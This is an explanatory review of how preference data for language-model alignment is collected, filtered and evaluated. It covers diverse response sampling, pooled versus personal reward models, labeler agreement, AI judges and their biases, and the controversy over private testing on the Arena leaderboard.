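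No single model was most people's favorite. In the American sample, even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a random pick.

### When the responses are all alike

Recruiting different people reveals little about how their preferences differ if they all have to choose between similar responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, labelers can't express this difference, however many are recruited.

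The polling company YouGov first surveyed 3,000 people in each of the five countries to measure what they wanted. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four responses written to reflect different values. The survey focused on two contrasts from research on world values: religious and traditional against secular and rational, and economic and physical security against self-expression.

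Preferences varied widely within each country but little between countries. Some of the variation within countries must be chance, since each person saw only about seven requests for each contrast. The result still suggests that nationality is a poor guide to what someone wants from an everyday answer. Countries might differ more on controversial subjects.

The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Their English responses were nearly all secular and favored self-expression, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure depends on where one divides the two scales, because most people scored near the middle of both. The lack of variety is clear even without this figure, because when a model independently wrote four responses to the same prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

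One solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which the model writes all four responses together and is told to make them represent diverse values. Each response then makes similar ones less likely. With this method, traditional responses appeared in 60% of sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on training with PRISM's prompts. An AI judge labeled the pairs according to one chosen value at a time, and the researchers checked whether a model could learn to express that value. Models fine-tuned on independently written responses beat the original model only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When a single model generated the responses with the new method, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. The same AI judge also scored the results, so the experiment shows that the new method made the preference learnable, but not that people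 would like the new responses. Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment.

### One reward model or many?

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons to train a single reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that pooling averages conflicting preferences and favors the majority. Reinforcement learning can then make the imbalance much worse. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. An accurate Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.41 points higher. If the two responses start out equally likely and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the best policy produces A 58 times as often as B. The 40% who prefer B would get it less than 2% of the time.

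Separate reward models for different groups avoid some of this loss. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that reward models for particular groups of labelers predicted those groups' choices better. It did not test the responses of language models trained with these reward models, or weigh the gain against the extra computation. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains country-specific reward models on PRISM data from seven countries. People in the same country disagreed so much in Meta's survey that national models would still leave many of them in a minority.

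A separate model for each person could in principle serve everyone, but each model would have very little data to learn from. The best test so far is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to try four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without knowing which was which, though one version used a larger Llama model for some participants. One version was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings with direct preference optimization. Another also learned a short code for each person, equivalent to ten extra tokens at the start of the prompt. The third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was the unmodified model.

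| Version | Chosen as the best first response | Rating compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and personal preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the rating gain without any information about the individual. The personal version scored another 1.5 points higher, a statistically significant difference, but its lead in participants' final rankings was not significant.

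This is good evidence for pooling, and PRISM's original survey suggests why it works. Participants agreed strongly that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they were divided on whether a model should reflect their values. A single reward model can learn the shared preferences from everyone's data, and those preferences probably matter in most conversations.

However, some of the pooled version's advantage came from longer answers. Its first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model. In these trials, each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen, so 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, compared with the pooled version's actual advantage of 31%. The personal version kept a significant lead over the unmodified model after an adjustment for length, so it had learned something other than to write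 longer answers.

The experiment may also underestimate what personal models can do. PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per person, and the responses they compared often expressed similar values. A personal model can't learn that someone prefers traditional answers if that person was never shown one. Old data seems to remain useful, since 92% of the returning participants said that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

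Newer methods try to learn more from each person's few comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one reward model can infer a new person's preferences from a handful of examples in its input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* uses the person's examples to update a small part of the reward model. Both approaches share most of what they learn across people, so they can keep the benefits of pooling. Community Alignment should allow a better test of them than PRISM because it has more than three times as many comparisons per person and its responses were written to differ.

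## Is careful labeling worth more than extra labels, and can AI do the labeling?

People who compare the same two responses often choose differently, even when they follow the same instructions. The agreement rate is how often two judges choose the same response, and it would be 50% if both picked at random.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labelers who supplied the training data, with each other | 73% |
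| InstructGPT | New labelers who had not taken the screening test, with each other | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Labelers with researchers | 63% |

Agreement depends heavily on what people compare, so these figures don't show which project labeled most carefully. Within the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. The 77% figure comes from summaries by one early model, but across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

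### Mistakes or differences of taste?

If 17% of labelers choose response B, they may have misread something or may prefer B. Counting votes can't distinguish these explanations because both produce the same split. In the summarization project, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if everyone independently differed from a common answer 17% of the time, whatever their reasons.

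Asking people to reconsider their labels is more informative. The summarization researchers agreed on 65–80% of comparisons when working alone, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Most of their disagreement therefore came from things they had overlooked or criteria they had not settled. But they were colleagues judging summaries against a shared definition of quality. Discussion would presumably resolve much less disagreement over questions such as whether a condolence message should mention God.

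More labels can offset random mistakes, but they can't remove differences of taste. A single label also doesn't show how divided people are, and measuring the split on every pair would cost too much. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that estimating a 70% preference to within 10 points takes 81 labels per pair at 95% confidence, and 28 even at 75%.

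### Seven thousand comparisons with several labelers each

NVIDIA spent its labeling budget on a small dataset with repeated labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged nearly every pair of responses. They used a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they had to prefer one response unless they thought both were too bad to compare.

The researchers kept the three closest ratings for each pair and averaged them. They dropped a pair if these three ratings spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, they would drop a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three ratings span four points. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Of roughly 10,000 pairs, 7,118 remained, so each comparison in the final dataset required about four to seven labels.

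They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it rose from 0.49 for the raw ratings to 0.88 for the final set. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding the ratings furthest from the others must bring the rest closer together. The rule also treats a minority's considered opinion the same as a careless rating.

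A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the small dataset with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5% on RewardBench. Multiplying each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3) raised the score to 92.7%. This weighting has much the same effect as repeating the clearest comparisons. The best version also used the labelers' separate helpfulness ratings and reached 94.1%, the highest score of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

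Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also cite earlier tests on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Llama models of the same size scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2's ratings, but no more than 60% after training on larger and noisier datasets such as HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so label quality may not explain the whole gap.

HelpSteer2 looks less impressive on a wider range of tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. The HelpSteer2 model averaged 63.6 on seven benchmarks, while the model trained on its successor HelpSteer3, which covers more tasks and languages, averaged 68.2. So careful labels did not fully make up for what the small dataset lacked. A reward model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4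 from the best single dataset.

### Forty million public comparisons

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI then tried to make the pooled data useful by checking its labels in two stages. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of these contained prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage covered fewer than a million comparisons and ran for eight rounds. For each comparison, language models described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Labelers used these notes to check a small share of the comparisons. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models on other matters, but made the final decision themselves.

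In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from AI judges and tested it on the human-checked labels. They searched the unchecked data for comparisons similar to the human-checked ones, taking eight for each one the reward model got wrong and fewer for each one it got right: four if it had given the correct choice a 60% probability, and one if it had given 95%. Several AI judges then labeled these comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions. This concentrated the labeling on the reward model's weaknesses and gave the AI judges relevant human decisions to follow.

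The second stage applied the first stage's results to tens of millions of comparisons without further human work. The researchers accepted a comparison's original label if it matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage. AI judges reassessed the rest. As a further filter, the researchers trained a second reward model only on human-checked labels and kept comparisons whose original labels matched its preference and that of either the AI judges or the first reward model. This left 26 million comparisons.

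They measured the effect of each kind of filtering on an early version with 16 million comparisons. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained during the first stage.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, without human examples | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
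| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected comparisons with their labels swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, another 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve the reward model, while filtered comparisons produced the project's largest gains. This fits WorldPM's finding that more forum votes did not improve predictions of subjective preferences. Swapping the labels the filter rejected helped because many of them were apparently backward. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had swapped.

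Within a single round, filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points and human filtering added 2.3. AI judges added 0.9 points more when given similar human-checked examples. Another experiment suggests that the human advantage depended on how the labelers worked. It started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same labelers judge three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

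| What labelers had | Gain |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also the notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI models and the full guidelines | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before relabeling already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. People who only read the two responses were hardly more useful than the AI judges. The value came from checking the responses, and the labelers used AI for some of that checking.

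The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the swapped comparisons raised this to 88.6. The new 8-billion-parameter reward model was also better for training a chat model than two of Skywork's older ones. On four chat tests scored by AI judges, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.0 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 52.3 with the new reward model, but only to 45.9 and 49.0 with the older ones.

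Some of this success came from avoiding hard cases, because labelers prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those where they couldn't tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. They also noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, though they did not study this closely.

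### Which comparisons should count?

Instead of relabeling a dataset, Lin and colleagues try to improve it by keeping the comparisons on which people probably agree most. They calculate that if a share *p* of people prefer the chosen response, treating the choice as unanimous misstates the comparison's loss by (1 − *p*) times the gap between the two responses' scores. With a gap of 1, the error is 0.27 when 73% of people agree and 0.05 when 95% do. This exaggerates the problem by assuming that the label always goes to the majority's choice. In real data with 73% agreement, about 27 of every 100 labels would go to the other response and correct the average.

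Since nobody knows *p*, Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on all the comparisons and kept those with the largest gaps between the two responses' scores. To check whether these gaps reflect agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. For comparisons with larger gaps, its judgments were more consistent and matched the original labels more often.

Training on the selected data raised policies' win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. It also raised the reward model's "calibrated accuracy", but this metric is estimated from the model's own score gaps, so overconfidence would raise it too.

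Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, look for agreement between aspects of quality. UltraFeedback has separate AI ratings for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and these conflict in nearly 30% of its samples. The researchers train a small reward model for each aspect, use it to score comparisons labeled for the other aspects, and keep the comparisons whose labels agree most with the models' scores. Training on the best 30% of the data with direct preference optimization worked better than training on all of it. They attribute conflicts mainly to poor data, but some conflicts are real. A response can be less truthful because it follows an instruction precisely, and removing such cases also removes examples of how to choose between the two.

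Lin and colleagues discard comparisons where the reward model is unsure, while Liu and colleagues, in Skywork's procedure, look for more of them to relabel. Relabeling keeps the information most useful for training the reward model, but it requires a source of better labels.

Weighting is a compromise that keeps every comparison and lets some count more than others. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn the weights from a small set of trusted comparisons. They train a reward model, calculate how a slight change in each comparison's weight would have changed the finished model's loss on the trusted set, and adjust the weights by

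$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{trusted}}}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of comparison *i* and η sets the size of the step. A comparison loses weight if it makes the trusted loss worse. The researchers repeat this many times, so the weights reflect each comparison's effect on the finished reward model and not someone's idea of what good data looks like.

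Their main dataset was 155,577 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). When they used trusted comparisons in science, mathematics and programming, weighting lowered the loss on new comparisons of this kind from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so training without weighting had helped very little in these subjects. Weighting also undid nearly all the damage from adding votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

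Driss and colleagues also tested training directly on the trusted comparisons. The best result at every budget came from reserving 250 of them for weighting and training on the rest. They then trained a simple formula to predict a comparison's weight from its text. Weights from a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on votes that the formula had never seen.

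This makes careful labels more useful but doesn't remove the need for them, because a mistake or a narrow taste in the trusted set will affect how much weight the rest of the data gets.

A developer can also choose which comparisons to label before paying for labels. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its method for picking informative pairs gives better data than random selection when labels are scarce. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active selection to choose which pairs of responses an AI judge should label. One of the selection methods it tests raised a model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 29% to 51%, but the average score of a policy trained on the same data rose by only 2.3 points, from 50.6.

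### Can AI replace the labelers?

Liu and colleagues estimate that an AI label often costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as a full human one. AI judges can also know more than the average labeler. Liu and colleagues found them more reliable on mathematics and programming, where few labelers are experts. In some cases, they saw expensive specialists as the only practical alternative to AI with search tools.

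AI-labeled datasets can also produce good reward models. In Skywork's test of 39 datasets, UltraFeedback averaged 68.8, about the same as HelpSteer3 and well above the 61.7 from 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes. But when the reward models had to predict Chatbot Arena visitors' choices, the human votes gave 69.4% accuracy and UltraFeedback 64.4%. The votes had the advantage of coming from the same website as the test. Even so, a dataset can do well on benchmarks without being the best predictor of a particular group's choices.

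Liu and colleagues also relabeled their human-checked comparisons in several ways and measured agreement with the original human labels.

| Who labeled | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

AI judges had the most trouble with subjective comparisons, where there is no fact to look up. The combined methods had an advantage because people using AI tools had produced the reference labels. Most of the AI judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole dataset, so their results don't show how well current models would do.

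In newer work, Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena comparisons, then trained one reward model on 45,000 human labels, another on 110,000 AI labels and a third on both. When every label counted equally, the model trained on human labels alone had the lowest loss, so adding the AI labels did not help. With learned weights, the combination was best, and the model trained on AI labels alone came much closer to the one trained on human labels. The AI labels evidently contained useful information, but with equal weights the reward model also learned Gemini's errors. Some of the difference may come from overconfidence, because if an AI judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, its labels don't reflect how divided people are.

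Buying more AI labels doesn't fix such errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers a response and the probability that the AI judge does. Suppose 60% of people prefer A but the AI judge picks it 70% of the time. A million AI labels would give an estimate very close to 70%, which is 10 points too high. An estimate from 24 human labels would have a typical error of 10 points, but adding more human labels would reduce it.

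Biases can also come from how the comparison is presented to the judge. People labeling HelpSteer2 preferred the second response 5 percentage points more often than the first, perhaps partly because stronger models had written it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude was between 25% and 75%. Skywork's researchers therefore randomized the order of the responses and combined several AI judges, which removes biases specific to one judge but not those that all the judges share.

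### Sending only some comparisons to people

If AI judges are reliable on only some comparisons, a developer can save human labels for the rest. HyPER, a 2025 routing method, trains reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels and learns to predict how well a new mixture will work. It then sends comparisons to people or AI according to the mixture it predicts will work best. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that HyPER's experiments cover only reward models and best-of-N, which leaves open whether the gains would hold with direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

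*Who Should We Listen to More?* examines whose preferences are captured less accurately when AI supplies the labels that people don't. It assigns a limited number of human labels and judges the result by how well the training data represents several types of user. An AI judge may predict the majority's preferences well but a minority's badly, in which case a developer who looked only at average accuracy would send too few of the minority's comparisons to people.

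### What labels cost, and how many developers still buy

Skywork's labelers spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final dataset, for somewhere between $8,000 and $82,000. The real cost was higher because some of the researchers labeled without pay.

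These prices would be too low for slower work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labelers took 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. A thousand such comparisons would take 116 hours, and at $0.50 per comparison, labelers would earn $4.30 an hour.

Labelers spend most of their time reading, so asking them for more detail adds little time. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, 9% longer. The researchers then used an AI model to create an extra training pair for each disliked passage, which gave about 10 pairs instead of one. These pairs overlap heavily, as the pairs from a ranking do, so they don't contain 10 times as much information.

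Liu and colleagues recommend buying enough human labels to train a good filter, on the order of 100,000 for a large project, and spending the rest of the budget on automatic methods. At their example prices, $25,000 buys 50,000 careful human labels, 500,000 AI labels guided by human examples, or 2.5 million automatically filtered comparisons.

Commercial contracts are larger. Lambert describes a small one as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. The developer often has to discard more of the early batches while the instructions are still changing, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the developer's training system isn't ready by then, the comparisons keep arriving and can become outdated, since they come from a model that the developer will soon replace. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference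 data that they never used in a final model.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much human preference data they use in 2026. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and collection methods. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense of human data by using AI feedback or existing reward models. Lambert says that where developers still pay people, much of the work is now writing prompts and tackling problems at the limit of what models can do, instead of comparing responses.

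## How do people and AI judges measure whether an answer is what the user wanted?

The usual way to compare two language models is to give both the same prompt and ask a judge which response is better. The judge may be a hired labeler, the user who wrote the prompt or another language model. The judge gives a single verdict that covers accuracy, tone, length and how well the response follows the instruction.

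### From verdicts to ratings

If every model faces the same baseline model on the same prompts, their win rates are directly comparable. Ties commonly count as half a win, so a model with 55 wins, 20 ties and 25 losses has a win rate of 65%. A win rate of 40% against a strong baseline may indicate a better model than 65% against a weak one, and when nearly every model beats the baseline, win rates no longer distinguish them.

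Elo ratings put models with different opponents on one scale. They use the Bradley–Terry model in different units. If one model leads another by *D* points, its expected win rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. The leading model should therefore win 64% of the time.

| Elo lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
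| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A win rate *P* can also be converted back to an Elo lead, *D* = 400 log₁₀(*P*/(1−*P*)). InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a lead of 301 points. Bai and colleagues found that labelers preferred responses from one of Anthropic's RLHF models to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of 49 points. A 1-point gap between two reward model scores corresponds to 174 Elo points.

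Ratings also predict how often one model would beat another when the two have never been compared directly. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. The prediction can fail if preferences are circular or if the models are good at different things. As with reward model scores, someone has to choose a zero point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rates the others relative to it.

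### Other people's prompts, or one's own

InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. Anthropic's labelers wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, but they could still misjudge whether a response provided it. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet the labelers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

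People who judge responses to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the responses. Separating the two roles makes long conversations impractical, because the writer would have to wait for someone else to choose a response before continuing.

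In the largest public test, users both write the prompts and judge the answers. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types any prompt and sees responses from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the left response, the right response, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

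The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once. Some pairs of models are compared more often than others, so it weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models may share a rank when their intervals overlap.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same battles. These experts didn't know which model wrote each response, and spent three to five minutes per pair checking facts with tools such as search engines. The table shows how often each judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo to two weaker models.

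| Judge | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| First expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 78.8% | 79.4% |

Arena users agreed with the experts on 73–83% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 79–90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The users' votes still favored the better model but understated its lead. Against Llama, its win rate corresponds to a lead of 254 Elo points in the users' votes, compared with 329 and 370 in the experts'. Careless voting pulls win rates toward 50%, so models that differ mainly in accuracy can look closer on Arena than they are.

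### Correcting votes for style

Visitors may also vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organization that then ran Arena tried to separate this from the rest of an answer's appeal. It added style to the formula for the chance that A beats B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

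Each β is a model's score. The four *z* values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, *z* depends on the difference divided by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in an answer of 40 tokens than in one of 520. All the β and γ values are fitted together. Two models with the same β should win equally often when their answers have the same style.

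Length mattered most, with a γ of 0.249. One unit of extra length on the normalized scale would raise an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Lists had the next largest γ, at 0.031. Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the formula, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

Correcting for style changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The drops don't prove that the two mini models had won through style alone, because the formula can credit to length some of the improvement that comes from better content. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomized experiments to measure the effect of style properly.

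Tone also affects which responses users prefer. In a 2025 analysis, Arena had an AI model classify the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. When Arena corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long each response took to load.

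### The dispute over private testing

The experimental Llama 4 model caused a controversy in April 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The team found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

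Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates quality because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose the higher score benefits from this noise.

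The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The two scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to a 53% win rate against an equally good model. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains in their simulations, of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. Much of a large gain would also come from real differences between versions, and a developer who picks a better version deserves a higher score, at least if Arena's voters are the right judges.

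Singh and colleagues also argued that Arena gave large companies far more data. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and fully open-source models another 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, but the researchers' two figures for open models add up to a similar 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

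This data could help a developer train for the test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and raised Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that training on prompts like Arena's can raise a model's score without making it better in general.

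Arena said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several versions if Arena had capacity. It also promised to state explicitly that developers could enter several versions, which the earlier rules had evidently left unclear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately. Since September 2025, however, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. These new votes remove the luck of choosing the best private score, but not any advantage from training on Arena's data.

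### Letting a language model judge

People's votes arrive slowly, and a developer may want to test a new version every day. Three benchmarks made AI judges popular for such frequent testing. MT-Bench uses open-ended questions with follow-ups, AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard does the same on difficult prompts from Arena.

The judge receives the user's request, both responses and instructions for comparing them. When comparing pairs in MT-Bench, the judge is instructed to ignore the order and length of the responses, explain its reasoning and end with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. In Arena-Hard, the judge is instructed to write its own answer to the prompt first. MT-Bench can also have the judge score a single response from 1 to 10.

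The choice of prompts affects the result as much as the choice of judge. In a test by Chiang and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. Easy prompts can make models of very different ability look equal, which is why the Arena-Hard benchmark leaves them out.

GPT-4 agreed with Arena's users on 76% of the battles that the experts had relabeled, and with the experts on 76–81%, so it was about as reliable as an ordinary user. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether errors are random or consistently favor one kind of answer.

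Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* and tested for three such biases. To measure position bias, they had the judge compare two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer. A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

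Padding answers with reworded copies of points already made fooled GPT-4 in 9% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model in 91%. GPT-4 and Claude also appeared to favor their own answers, but the data was too limited to confirm this. In the experts' battles, GPT-4 preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama less often than people did, so a judge does not always favor a related model.

Human voters have comparable biases. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favored the model on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier responses. Arena now corrects for both biases.

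### AlpacaEval's correction for length

AlpacaEval's original win rates were easy to raise by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* with a method much like the one that LMSYS later used. For each model they fit

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q\,+\,c\,\tanh(\Delta L/s)\,+\,h)}}$$

Here *q* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and *h* adjusts for how hard the instruction is for each of them. Δ*L* is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and *c* is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point extra words make no difference. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

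Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are all one standard deviation longer, and *c* is 0.8. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which raises the win rate from 50% to 65%. If the answers were three standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise only to 69%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be either concise or detailed and comparing the results with its normal answers. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Changing the prompt alone could therefore have moved a model far up or down the original ranking.

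Corrected scores also matched Arena's ranking better, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also favored length, and Arena had not yet introduced its own style correction. The better match therefore shows only that the AI judge had favored length more than people did. We can't tell from it how long an answer a user actually needed.

### Preferred, but not necessarily what the user asked for

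Even an unbiased preference doesn't show that the preferred answer did what the user asked. Arena has a separate ranking for prompts that contain specific instructions, which made up 21% of new prompts in the 2025 data that LMArena released. An AI classifier selects these prompts, but people still vote for the answer they prefer overall. A model can therefore rank highly for following instructions because people like its answers, whether or not those answers followed the instructions.

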